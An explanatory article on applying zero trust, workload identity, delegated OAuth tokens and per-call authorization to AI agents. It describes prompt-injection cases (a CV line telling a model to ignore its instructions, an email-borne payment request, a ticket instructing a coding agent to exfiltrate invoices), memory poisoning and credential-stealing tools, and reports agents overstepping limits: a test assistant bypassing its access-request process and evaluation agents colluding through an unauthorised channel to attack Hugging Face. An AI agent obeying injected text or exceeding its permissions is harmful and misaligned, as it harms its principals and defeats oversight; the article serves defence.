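# Zero trust and deep artifact assessment for AI agents

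## What zero trust and artifact assessment mean for an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. Organisations use agents to sort support tickets, approve purchases and write code, which involves reading a lot of material written by strangers. Two older security practices apply to the risk this creates. Zero trust is an architecture in which a system authenticates and authorises every access request on current evidence, wherever the request comes from. Artifact assessment means opening and testing a file, package, model or document instead of relying on its source. Roughly, zero trust limits what an agent can do, and artifact assessment checks what goes into the agent and what comes out.

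### The parts of an agent

An agent's model only turns a prompt into text. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the caller puts back into the prompt. The software around the model, called the harness, does the rest. It builds the prompt, lists the available tools, runs whichever tool call the model writes, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the task ends. *SkVM* (2026) gives Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw as examples of widely used harnesses.

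A tool is code that an agent can call, for example to read a file or run a command. Agents discover and call many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for using tools offered by a separate program, the MCP server. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Memory holds notes from earlier tasks. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens the agent uses to access outside services. According to *MalTool* (2026), they are commonly stored in an ordinary configuration file on the same file system as the memory.

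Researchers draw the lines between these parts differently. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, treats MCP and memory as pieces of the harness. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) keeps memory and skills outside it, as artifacts that persist between tasks and that someone may alter in the meantime, which is the more useful division for a defender. The same paper splits the harness into two functions. One builds the context, selecting what the model sees from the task, the history, the memory and the installed skills. The other turns the model's output into an action. Outside text has to pass through the context-building function to influence the model, and the model's output has to pass through the action function to affect anything else. Part by part, the crossings look like this:

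| Part | What enters from outside | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights from whoever trained it; every prompt | Text, including tool calls |
| Harness | Updates and plugins | Tool calls to run; prompts, which travel to the provider if the model runs there |
| Tools | Web pages, files, command output | File changes, commands, messages |
| MCP servers | Tool descriptions and results | The data in each call |
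| Skills | The package, often from a public marketplace | Whatever its scripts write or send |
| Memory | Summaries of things the agent read earlier | Passages that return in later prompts |
| Credentials | Keys that the operator issues | Access to other systems, or the keys themselves after a theft |

A tool is code, and *MalTool* notes that an installed tool inherits the agent's privileges, including access to the files that hold memory and credentials. A malicious tool can therefore copy the credentials directly, without the model outputting them.

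Memory poses another problem because material can enter it long before it does any harm. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which an instruction lies dormant in long-term memory until an event in a later session triggers it. In the paper's model, every memory entry includes its source and a trust score, so a defender can still trace its origin weeks later.

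### Zero trust, and what it replaced

Companies used to guard the perimeter of their networks with firewalls, and people logged in on the inside could reach many systems. An attacker who got through could do the same by moving from machine to machine. Remote work, personal devices and cloud services then left many companies without a single perimeter to guard. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against trusting network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust".

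The standard reference is Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its authors, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. They set out seven tenets:

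1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
2. All communication needs securing, whatever its network location. A request from inside the company's own network must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access comes one session at a time, with the least privilege that will complete the task, and access to one resource brings no automatic access to another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It takes in the state of the requester's identity, the application and the device, and it may also take in behaviour, time of day or reported attacks.
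5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its assets and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access and continue during it, with fresh checks when, for example, the requester asks for a new resource or behaves oddly.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

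Rose and colleagues call these an ideal, and accept that a given design may not meet all of them in pure form.

A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path carries out the decision. Rose and colleagues trace a request from an employee whose company laptop needs to reach a human resources database. Client software on the laptop catches the request and forwards it to a policy administrator, which passes it to a policy engine. The administrator and engine together form the decision point. The engine evaluates the request against the policy, using the employee's identity and role, the laptop's condition, past behaviour and current threat reports, then logs its decision. If the request is approved, the administrator sets up a channel between the client software and a gateway directly in front of the database, supplying a session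 key or something similar. The client software and gateway together form the enforcement point, and the database communicates only with the gateway. The administrator closes the channel when the work ends, or earlier if the session times out or the employee fails to reauthenticate.

The enforcement point cannot apply policy to anything that happens behind it, so its location matters a great deal. Rose and colleagues compare the space behind it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone is considered trusted because they have passed the same checkpoint. Zero trust shrinks that space by moving the enforcement point as close to each resource as possible.

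SP 800-207 wasn't written with language models in mind, but it carries over to agents fairly easily because it includes applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that request access. An agent can take the employee's place in the example, with a tool call as the request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for a planned NIST project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list SP 800-207 among the guidelines to apply to agents, along with identity standards such as OAuth. They also ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A policy writer can start from an employee's job description, but an agent chooses its steps while it runs.

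The third tenet also needs a stricter reading for agents. A person's session with a database may involve a handful of queries, while an agent can make tool calls for hours, on inputs that nobody had seen when the session opened. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that if a system checks permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker who later compromises a component can keep using the stale approval. Checking each call takes time, but it is closer to the publication's own definition, which describes decisions made per request.

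### Three levels of artifact assessment

An artifact is any discrete item that an agent loads, reads or produces, such as a model file, a package, a skill, a tool description or a memory entry. An artifact can be assessed at three depths.

Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made the artifact, from what and by which process. A digital signature, a familiar example, shows that the holder of a certain key signed exactly these bytes. It exposes any tampering after the signing, and a computer can check it almost instantly. Static inspection lists the artifact's components without running it, matches them against known vulnerabilities and looks for suspicious code or hidden text. Dynamic inspection runs the artifact in an isolated environment and records which files it touches, which processes it starts and which addresses it contacts.

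An attack involving Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, shows why the first level is not enough. In an article published by the software-security vendor ReversingLabs, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs says the attacker did not change the library's own code. The package had a valid signature, legitimate provenance and a clean software bill of materials (the list of its components), but it still installed a remote-access Trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the machine. ReversingLabs sells the kind of analysis that the article recommends, so it is not a neutral source. The argument still holds, because a signature only identifies the signer, and an attacker who controls the signer's account or build system can use it to sign malware.

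Static and dynamic inspection overlap more than their names suggest. Jasmine Noel of ReversingLabs argues that analysis of a compiled program can identify its likely behaviours without executing it, and faster than a test run could. She also describes hidden capabilities that activate only under specific circumstances. A short test run will miss those if the circumstances never arise, so dynamic inspection cannot simply replace static inspection.

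If a skill or document contains no code, "what it does when run" can only mean what an agent does after reading it. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) studies skills that insert guidance into an agent's context before the user has typed anything. This guidance shapes how the model interprets later requests, and the paper argues that static analysis cannot detect it, because there is no malicious code to find.

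A "deep" assessment goes beyond names, sources and signatures, but no standard defines how far. Software supply-chain vendors are the main users of the term. ReversingLabs recommends "deep file and binary analysis" of anything produced by a pipeline that includes an agent. Its competitor JFrog advertises deep recursive scanning through all layers of an artifact, which means unpacking archives inside archives. A buyer should ask which of the three levels a product covers.

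### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow instructions from someone other than its principal, the person or organisation it works for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction rather than as data.

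Security engineers have seen the same confusion between data and instructions in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the user's input separately from the command, so that the database never interprets it as one. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted passages or training the model to give them less weight, but he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent them completely. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

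The phrase "confused deputy" goes back to Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a bug at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the administrators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to write to the file, but no check had failed. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and no way to specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would then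 have had to supply permission along with the file's name.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. This can happen to agents in two ways, which call for different defences. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) covers the case in which the user requests something they aren't permitted to access. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of requester and resource. The deputy is confused when (user, target) is not in R but (agent, target) is, and the agent carries out the request. For example, an employee without access to the HR database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has administrative access, fetches the figures. A decision point that checks the user's rights instead of the agent's will stop this.

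Checking the user's rights will not stop an injected instruction, because the user often does have the right to take the action. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, and the read-only restriction is lost in the handoff. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain has authenticated its caller correctly, but it cannot detect that the request came from an email.

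The log of such an event looks ordinary because it records a known agent, a valid credential and a permitted action. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments, leaving audit logs that "appear legitimate" and delay detection. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hijacked authorized agent on a shared supercomputer. Authentication succeeds because the agent has the user's valid credentials, authorization succeeds because the user may read the files, and network monitoring shows encrypted traffic to the model provider, which the site has already approved. The paper concludes that zero trust as sites practise it today, which focuses on who is asking and in what context, is necessary but insufficient for agents. Anthropic's *Zero Trust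 for AI agents* (2026) also says that traditional access controls will not prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

Inspection aims to catch hostile text or code before it reaches the model or the machine, but it will miss some. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Whatever gets past inspection can do anything the agent's permissions allow, and only access control can keep those permissions small. Each control covers a failure that the other does not, so an attacker can plan around the gap in a deployment that has only one. The two controls also support each other. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. To apply the rule,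 the decision point needs provenance information that identifies whose text is in the prompt.

### A coding agent and a bug ticket

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs. A customer reports in a ticket that exporting an invoice to a spreadsheet crashes the program when the date is written with the day before the month. A developer assigns the ticket to the agent, and the harness copies the customer's text into the prompt.

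The agent reads the repository, which holds the company's own code along with third-party code and documentation that developers have copied in over the years. It chooses a date-handling package and adds it from a public registry. It loads a skill for writing regression tests, which someone on the team downloaded from a marketplace and which includes a script. It queries an MCP server run by an outside error-tracking company and receives crash reports. Last, it opens a pull request, a proposed change to the company's code that a reviewer can accept or reject.

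ReversingLabs describes a similar assistant that has access to a team's repository, build pipeline and package registry, and that the team trusts because it has always behaved correctly. Under zero trust, past good behavior is not a reason to trust an agent. The agent in this case acts for the developer who assigned the ticket, and it holds credentials for the repository and the error-tracking service. The customer has no account on either system, but the customer's words are in the prompt from the first step.

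## Giving an agent an identity and delegated authority

The coding agent needs access to the company's repository, and the quickest way to provide it is to let the agent use the developer's login. Teams often do this without really deciding to, by running the agent on a developer's laptop under the developer's account. The agent can then open whatever the developer can. Another shortcut is to paste an API key, a long string that a service accepts in place of a login, into a configuration file. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, treats both as old mistakes that companies are repeating with agents.

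### Why a borrowed login is a problem

A repository applies its rules to the account that makes the request. Suppose the agent uses the account of Dana, the developer who assigned the ticket. A rule that lets the agent propose changes but not merge them would then stop Dana from merging too. The company can't hold the agent to tighter limits than Dana's while they share an account.

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log entry under an employee's account may not reveal whether the employee acted, an agent acted for the employee, or an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives a hypothetical example in which Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard, and the assistant uses a shared administrator account. The log records that a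 service account granted the access, but it doesn't show Emily's request or anyone's approval. The article also describes a similar failure its author saw in a real test assistant. Nobody had attacked the assistant, but when a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, it skipped the access request it was built to file and tried the permission system directly.

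NIST notes that an API key does not prove who is calling and usually gives broad access to a service. If five agents share one key, the log records all five under one name, and revoking the key to stop one agent also stops the other four.

NIST's remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. In practice this takes workload identity to establish which program is calling, and delegation to establish on whose behalf.

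### Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

A workload is a running program. It could prove its identity with a password, but then someone has to store the password where the program can read it, and a thief may be able to read it there too. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform vouch for the program. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing such identities and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. For the coding agent, the process would run as follows:

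1. An administrator registers the agent with the SPIRE server. The entry pairs a name, such as `spiffe://company.example/coding-agent`, with a description of the program that may use it, for example a certain container image running under a certain service account.
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on, using evidence such as a signed document from the cloud provider. (SPIRE calls this helper an agent too, but it has nothing to do with AI.)
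3. The harness starts and asks the helper for an identity. It sends no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is making the request, asks the container platform which image and account that process has, and compares the answers with the registered description.
4. If they match, the harness receives a private key and a certificate, signed by the server, that contains the agent's name. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it before it runs out.
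5. The harness connects to the repository over mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server presents a certificate. Here both sides present one, prove that they hold the matching private key, and check that an authority they trust signed the other's certificate. The repository reads the agent's name from the certificate and can apply rules to it.

Nobody has had to paste a secret into a file, and a stolen certificate and key stop working within the hour. The repository can now also distinguish the agent from Dana.

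SPIRE attests only a process in a container. Two agents running in the same process get the same name, and so do two hundred copies of one agent unless the administrator registers them separately. Spruce Systems (2026), an identity-software company that responded to the NIST paper, wants every agent to have a unique identifier within its operating environment. The attestation also doesn't cover what the agent loads after it starts. If a teammate adds a new skill at runtime, the container image is unchanged and the check still passes. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, has a related concern about "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorization stays the same.

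Kantara also warns of identities that outlive their agents. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, as a possible way to revoke these identities. This only works for agents the company knows about. Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents.

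### Delegation by token exchange

A certificate identifies the coding agent, but the agent works for many developers with different rights. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may even act for several principals within a single task. The repository must therefore determine whose authority the agent is using for each request.

OAuth, the usual standard for this, uses tokens, which are pieces of data, often signed, that a service accepts as evidence of permission. When Dana signs in, the company's identity provider issues a token for her. The harness could forward it to the repository, but the token would again identify only Dana. OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation and distinguishes it from delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the party acting for the user.

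Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the exchange with Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. The harness sends Dana's token to the provider and asks for a new one with a different audience (the service that should accept it), a narrower scope (the permitted actions) and a shorter lifetime. The provider checks Dana's token and the agent's own identity, then issues the new token. An illustrative one for the coding agent could contain:

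```json
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/coding-agent" },
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "scope": "code.read branch.write pull-request.open",
  "iat": 1794819600,
  "exp": 1794820200
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer, `sub` the subject (Dana), and `act` the actor (the agent). `aud` is the audience, so the error-tracking service should reject this token if the agent sends it there by mistake. The scope lets the agent read code, write to a branch and open a pull request, but not merge one. The last two fields give the issue and expiry times, ten minutes apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. The provider signs the whole token, so the agent cannot widen its own scope without invalidating the signature.

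With both identities in hand, the repository can allow only what passes three tests:

permitted actions = Dana's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ the token's scope

This handles the case where an employee asks a powerful agent for salaries she isn't allowed to see, because her own rights are now part of the calculation. But the token only supplies the inputs, so someone still has to configure the provider or the repository to apply all three.

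Suppose the coding agent now passes the regression tests to a second agent, which needs to read the code but not change it. The coding agent asks the provider for a token addressed to the testing agent and sends it along with the task. The testing agent presents that token to the provider, together with its own certificate, and receives this one for the repository:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
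  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/testing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/coding-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "code-repository",
  "scope": "code.read",
  "iat": 1794819720,
  "exp": 1794819900
}
```

Dana is still the subject. The testing agent is the current actor, and the coding agent is now one level down as the previous actor. The scope is now limited to reading, and the token lasts three minutes.

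Under RFC 8693, a service should base its decision on the subject, the current actor and the other top-level fields, and treat earlier actors as information only. An investigator can reconstruct the chain afterwards, but the repository isn't supposed to refuse a request because of an earlier agent. The standard also lets the provider's policy determine whether each new token is narrower than the last. In the invoice example, a read-only restriction disappeared when one agent passed work to another, and a carelessly configured provider could allow the same thing here.

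Scopes are also fairly broad. `pull-request.open` covers every pull request in the repository, including ones unrelated to the ticket. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can narrow a request to one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard (Biometric Update's example). Deciding whether a particular tool call is acceptable still requires a separate policy check.

### Trust in a service the user never sees

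Red Hat uses three parties to explain why token exchange is needed: a client A, an agent platform B, and a tool or second agent C that B calls. A authenticates to B, and B separately authenticates to C. A depends on both B and C, but it has established trust only with B and trusts C because B does.

In the bug-ticket example, A is Dana, B is the coding agent's platform and C is the error-tracking company's MCP server. Dana may not know that C is involved. If B uses a shared key, the key doesn't identify Dana to C. Red Hat says this is common in current deployments on its own platform, where agents register with a fixed ID and secret, obtain tokens that carry no information about the user, and sometimes call tools through shared tokens with broad access.

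Token exchange gives C information about whom the agent is acting for, in this case Dana, and with what limits, but it gives Dana no information about C. Red Hat therefore adds workload attestation, which lets a request go ahead only if C proves that it is running in a trusted state. SPIRE can supply part of that proof inside one company. The error-tracking server belongs to another company, so the two companies would first have to recognise each other's signing authorities, and Dana's company would still be relying on the other company's account of its own software. Attestation also can't establish whether a crash report contains hostile text. Red Hat describes all this on a blog about emerging technologies, with a warning that the technologies covered there aren't part of its supported products unless it says otherwise.

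### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

As written, Dana's tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it until it expires. The `act` field doesn't help, because it names the coding agent no matter who sends the token. Agents carry tokens across networks and between tools, which gives thieves more places to steal them, and software can do a lot of damage in ten minutes.

A recent incident shows how poorly controlled credentials can help an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. Biometric Update reports that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation set up an unauthorised communication channel, and around 700 joined the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. They also exploited software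 vulnerabilities, so better credentials alone might not have stopped them.

A key-bound token is useless without the matching private key. One way to bind a token to a key is DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), an OAuth extension. The harness creates a key pair, and the identity provider puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the harness signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the signature comes from the key whose fingerprint is in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce that signature, and a copied statement won't work for a different request. Another way is to bind the token to the harness's mutual TLS certificate, which suits a company that already runs SPIRE.

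NIST says DPoP can mitigate many token thefts. DPoP does less against a malicious tool running with the agent's privileges, which may be able to copy the key along with the token or get the harness to sign on the tool's behalf. Preventing this depends on containment that keeps the key out of the tool's reach. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised broader guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

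### MCP authorization and the IETF drafts

MCP relies on the same standards. According to Booth and colleagues, OAuth, as defined in the OAuth 2.1 draft, was the protocol's primary method for authorising agents' access in February 2026. Under the November 2025 specification, an MCP server that uses OAuth must check that each token names that server as its audience, and must not pass the agent's token on to another service. Both rules protect against the kind of broken chain Red Hat describes.

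However, the same specification makes authorization optional. It also specifies that servers running as local programs should take credentials from their environment instead of using the OAuth process. On a developer's laptop, those credentials can again be a fixed API key. Red Hat's account, published three months after the specification, still describes agents frequently passing tokens straight through to other services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper, concludes that existing frameworks handle simple agent scenarios but that protocols such as MCP need clearer practices for authentication and authorization.

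NIST also raises a problem with MCP's elicitation feature, which lets software ask the user for more input during a task. The software could ask for a password, and if the user enters it, the agent is again impersonating them. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a hostile server can ignore the warning.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several drafts that address gaps in delegation. NIST's August post described these as emerging work:

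- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) extends workload identity to programs that call each other across different systems.
- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant deals with services that have their own identity systems, such as the error-tracking company. Dana's identity provider issues a signed assertion about her, and the error-tracking company's authorization server exchanges it for a token that its own services accept.
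- Transaction Tokens carry the user's identity and the authorization context through a chain of calls, with the aim of reducing authority as it passes along.

Other drafts come from individuals. *Agent Identity Registry* (May 2026) proposes that competing registrars issue identities to agents, with the highest trust tier for agents backed by security hardware and a lower one for software-only agents. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates it, so a vendor's claim to follow "an IETF draft" on agent identity may mean very little. It is more useful to know whether an IETF working group has adopted the draft. A company can already build most of the coding agent's setup with SPIFFE, token exchange and DPoP.

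### The NIST demonstration project

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, wants to show how these standards fit together for agents. Its concept paper by Booth and colleagues was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The paper proposed focusing on agents inside organisations, which can control both the agents and the systems they use, and leaving untrusted outside agents for later. It suggested three uses, which were office work, security operations, and software development and deployment. The last would include the coding agent.

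*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session by one of the February paper's co-authors, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal submissions. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors published ten tenets in the post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved in higher-stakes actions. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. The tenets also apply to consumer agents, a broader scope than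 the February paper's focus. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

Reports differ on how far the demonstration has got. FedScoop wrote that in September the NCCoE outlined an effort to demonstrate agent identity, authentication and authorization in a DevSecOps (combined software development, security and operations) environment. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, doesn't mention this. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) In mid-November the page still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments" and referred to a "potential" project whose draft description was yet to come. It offered a summary of the comments and invited feedback on a rolling basis. Galluzzo's session on 10 November also called the project "planned".

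FedScoop may be referring to a separate NCCoE project on DevSecOps. The draft guide for that project, NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), opened for comment on 24 September. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Explores AI's Role in DevSecOps*, NIST computer scientist Michael Ogata discusses agent identities and credentials in connection with that research. Either way, NIST has not yet finished a reference design for companies to copy. The planned end product is a practice guide with example implementations, and Biometric Update reports that demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings will come first.

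### A hijacked agent still passes

Suppose the company has built everything described here, and the customer's ticket contains a hidden instruction to add a line to the export code that sends a copy of every invoice to an outside address. The agent follows it. SPIRE renews the agent's certificate, because the container hasn't changed. The identity provider exchanges Dana's token, because she is signed in and the agent is allowed to act for her. The harness signs the request with the correct key, and the repository accepts the new branch and the pull request, because both are within the token's scope. The log correctly records that the coding agent opened a pull request for Dana.

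Traditional network, endpoint and identity monitoring may also miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, a gap that a NIST workshop identified in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The agent's separate identity still limits the damage. The agent cannot merge its own change, and once someone notices the problem, the security team can revoke the agent's access without locking Dana out. Short token expiry times offer limited protection, because a hijacked agent can keep requesting new tokens as long as Dana's session lasts. Each request will look legitimate, since the identity provider checks neither the customer's text nor the code the agent has written.

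## Deciding whether each action is allowed

The coding agent's token covers every pull request in the repository, including those unrelated to the ticket, so something has to check each tool call and its arguments before the call runs.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the check on whether an action is allowed has to run outside the model. A model usually but not always follows its instructions, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. Safety training still helps because the model then proposes fewer bad actions for the outside check to catch.

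By default, common agent frameworks don't re-authorise each call with its actual argument values. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three limit which tools a model can use, which it calls capability gating, but don't authorise the individual calls. An agent that has a payment tool for one supplier's invoice could then use it to pay anyone.

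### One call, step by step

Suppose the coding agent wants crash reports about the invoice export. The model writes a call to the error-tracking company's search tool, and the call goes through these steps:

1. The harness reads the tool name and arguments from the model's output. It passes them to the enforcement point instead of running the call.
2. The enforcement point gathers the evidence: the agent's certificate, Dana's token, the task, the sources of the text in the prompt and the number of calls so far.
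3. The decision point compares the evidence with the policy and returns one of three results: allow, deny or ask a person.
4. If the result is "allow", the enforcement point attaches the credential for the error-tracking service and forwards the call. The credential never enters the prompt.
5. If the result is "deny", the model receives an error message and can try something else.
6. The enforcement point logs the evidence and the decision. When the crash reports come back, it marks them as outside text before the harness adds them to the prompt.

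For a call that agent *a* makes for user *u*, using tool *t* with arguments *x* during task *k*, the policy could be:

```
allow the call only if
    valid(a, u)
    and t ∈ tools(k)
    and x ∈ limits(k, t)
    and recipients(t, x) ⊆ readers(x)
    and spent(k) + cost(t, x) ≤ budget(k)
```

Here `readers(x)` is everyone who may see the data in the arguments, and `recipients(t, x)` is everyone who would receive it. A single failed condition blocks the call. For the crash-report search, the conditions might be:

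| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's certificate and Dana's token are current |
| Tool | The list for this ticket includes the search tool |
| Arguments | The project is `invoice-export` |
| Data flow | The error-tracking company may see everything in the search phrase |
| Budget | The agent has made fewer than 20 searches for this ticket |

The data-flow condition is easy to overlook because a search looks like a read, but it also sends the search phrase outside the company. A hijacked agent could put a customer's bank details in that phrase. The budget can limit calls, money or time. *Authorization Architectures* points out that a call that is valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth.

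The same review compares six places to put the enforcement point:

| Location | What it can check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Tool names and arguments | An agent can avoid it by reaching the tool another way |
| In the harness | The task, earlier steps, calls to other agents | Works with only one framework |
| Around each tool | That tool's arguments | Misses side effects inside the tool |
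| At an MCP server or gateway | The resource, the operation and the token | May lack the task and the source of the request |
| In a sandbox | Files, network connections and processes | Cannot relate an action to the user's purpose |
| At the service itself | The final operation | Often knows only who holds the credential |

A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. For example, a coding agent with a command line could contact the error-tracking service through an ordinary web request, without using the search tool. A check at the service would catch that request but might lack information about the ticket. The review therefore recommends several layers of checks.

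### Roles, attributes and relationships

Companies already have ways to write access rules for people, and most agent platforms start from these.

Role-based access control grants permissions through roles. For example, a company might create a "coding agent" role that can read code, write to branches and open pull requests, then assign it to every coding agent. This is simple to administer, but an agent has the same permissions whether it is fixing a typo or rewriting the payment code.

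Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the request. A rule might let the agent read crash reports only if the ticket is open, Dana works on that product, and the reports contain no personal data. The rule works only if these facts are accurate, and *Authorization Architectures* warns that some of them may come from the model that the rule is supposed to control. If the harness uses the model to check whether a report contains personal data, an injected instruction can change the answer.

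Relationship-based access control follows links between people and things. Dana is assigned to the ticket, the ticket belongs to the invoicing project, and the project owns the repository, so the agent may open the repository for Dana. This method suits shared documents and projects, but it cannot express whether a series of steps still contributes to the work on the ticket.

A platform can combine attribute-based and relationship-based rules. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each running agent its own certificate and uses attribute-based rules to limit which services it can reach over the network. Relationship-based rules determine who can configure an agent and who can take part in its conversations. The platform also keeps credentials in the container that needs them, usually the one running the MCP server, and out of the container that drives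 the model. The paper compares the platform's features with those of four others but reports no attack tests.

According to *Authorization Architectures*, the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also restrict an agent to certain tools or services, but the agent's credential doesn't record which task justifies a call. The company can therefore verify that the coding agent may use the repository, but not that it needs to edit the login page to fix the invoice export.

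### Permissions for a single task

Broad permissions tend not to be narrowed later. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which identities used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. A person rarely uses most of these extra permissions, but an agent might. The paper also cites a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

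Least agency extends least privilege to what an agent may do unprompted: which tools it may use, how often, and how much it may do before it has to ask. For the coding agent, these limits start from the ticket, which requires it to read the invoicing code, search one project's crash reports, write to one branch and open one pull request. It needs each permission for only part of the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping privileges minimal throughout a task, because an agent can pass every check while still holding permissions it no longer needs.

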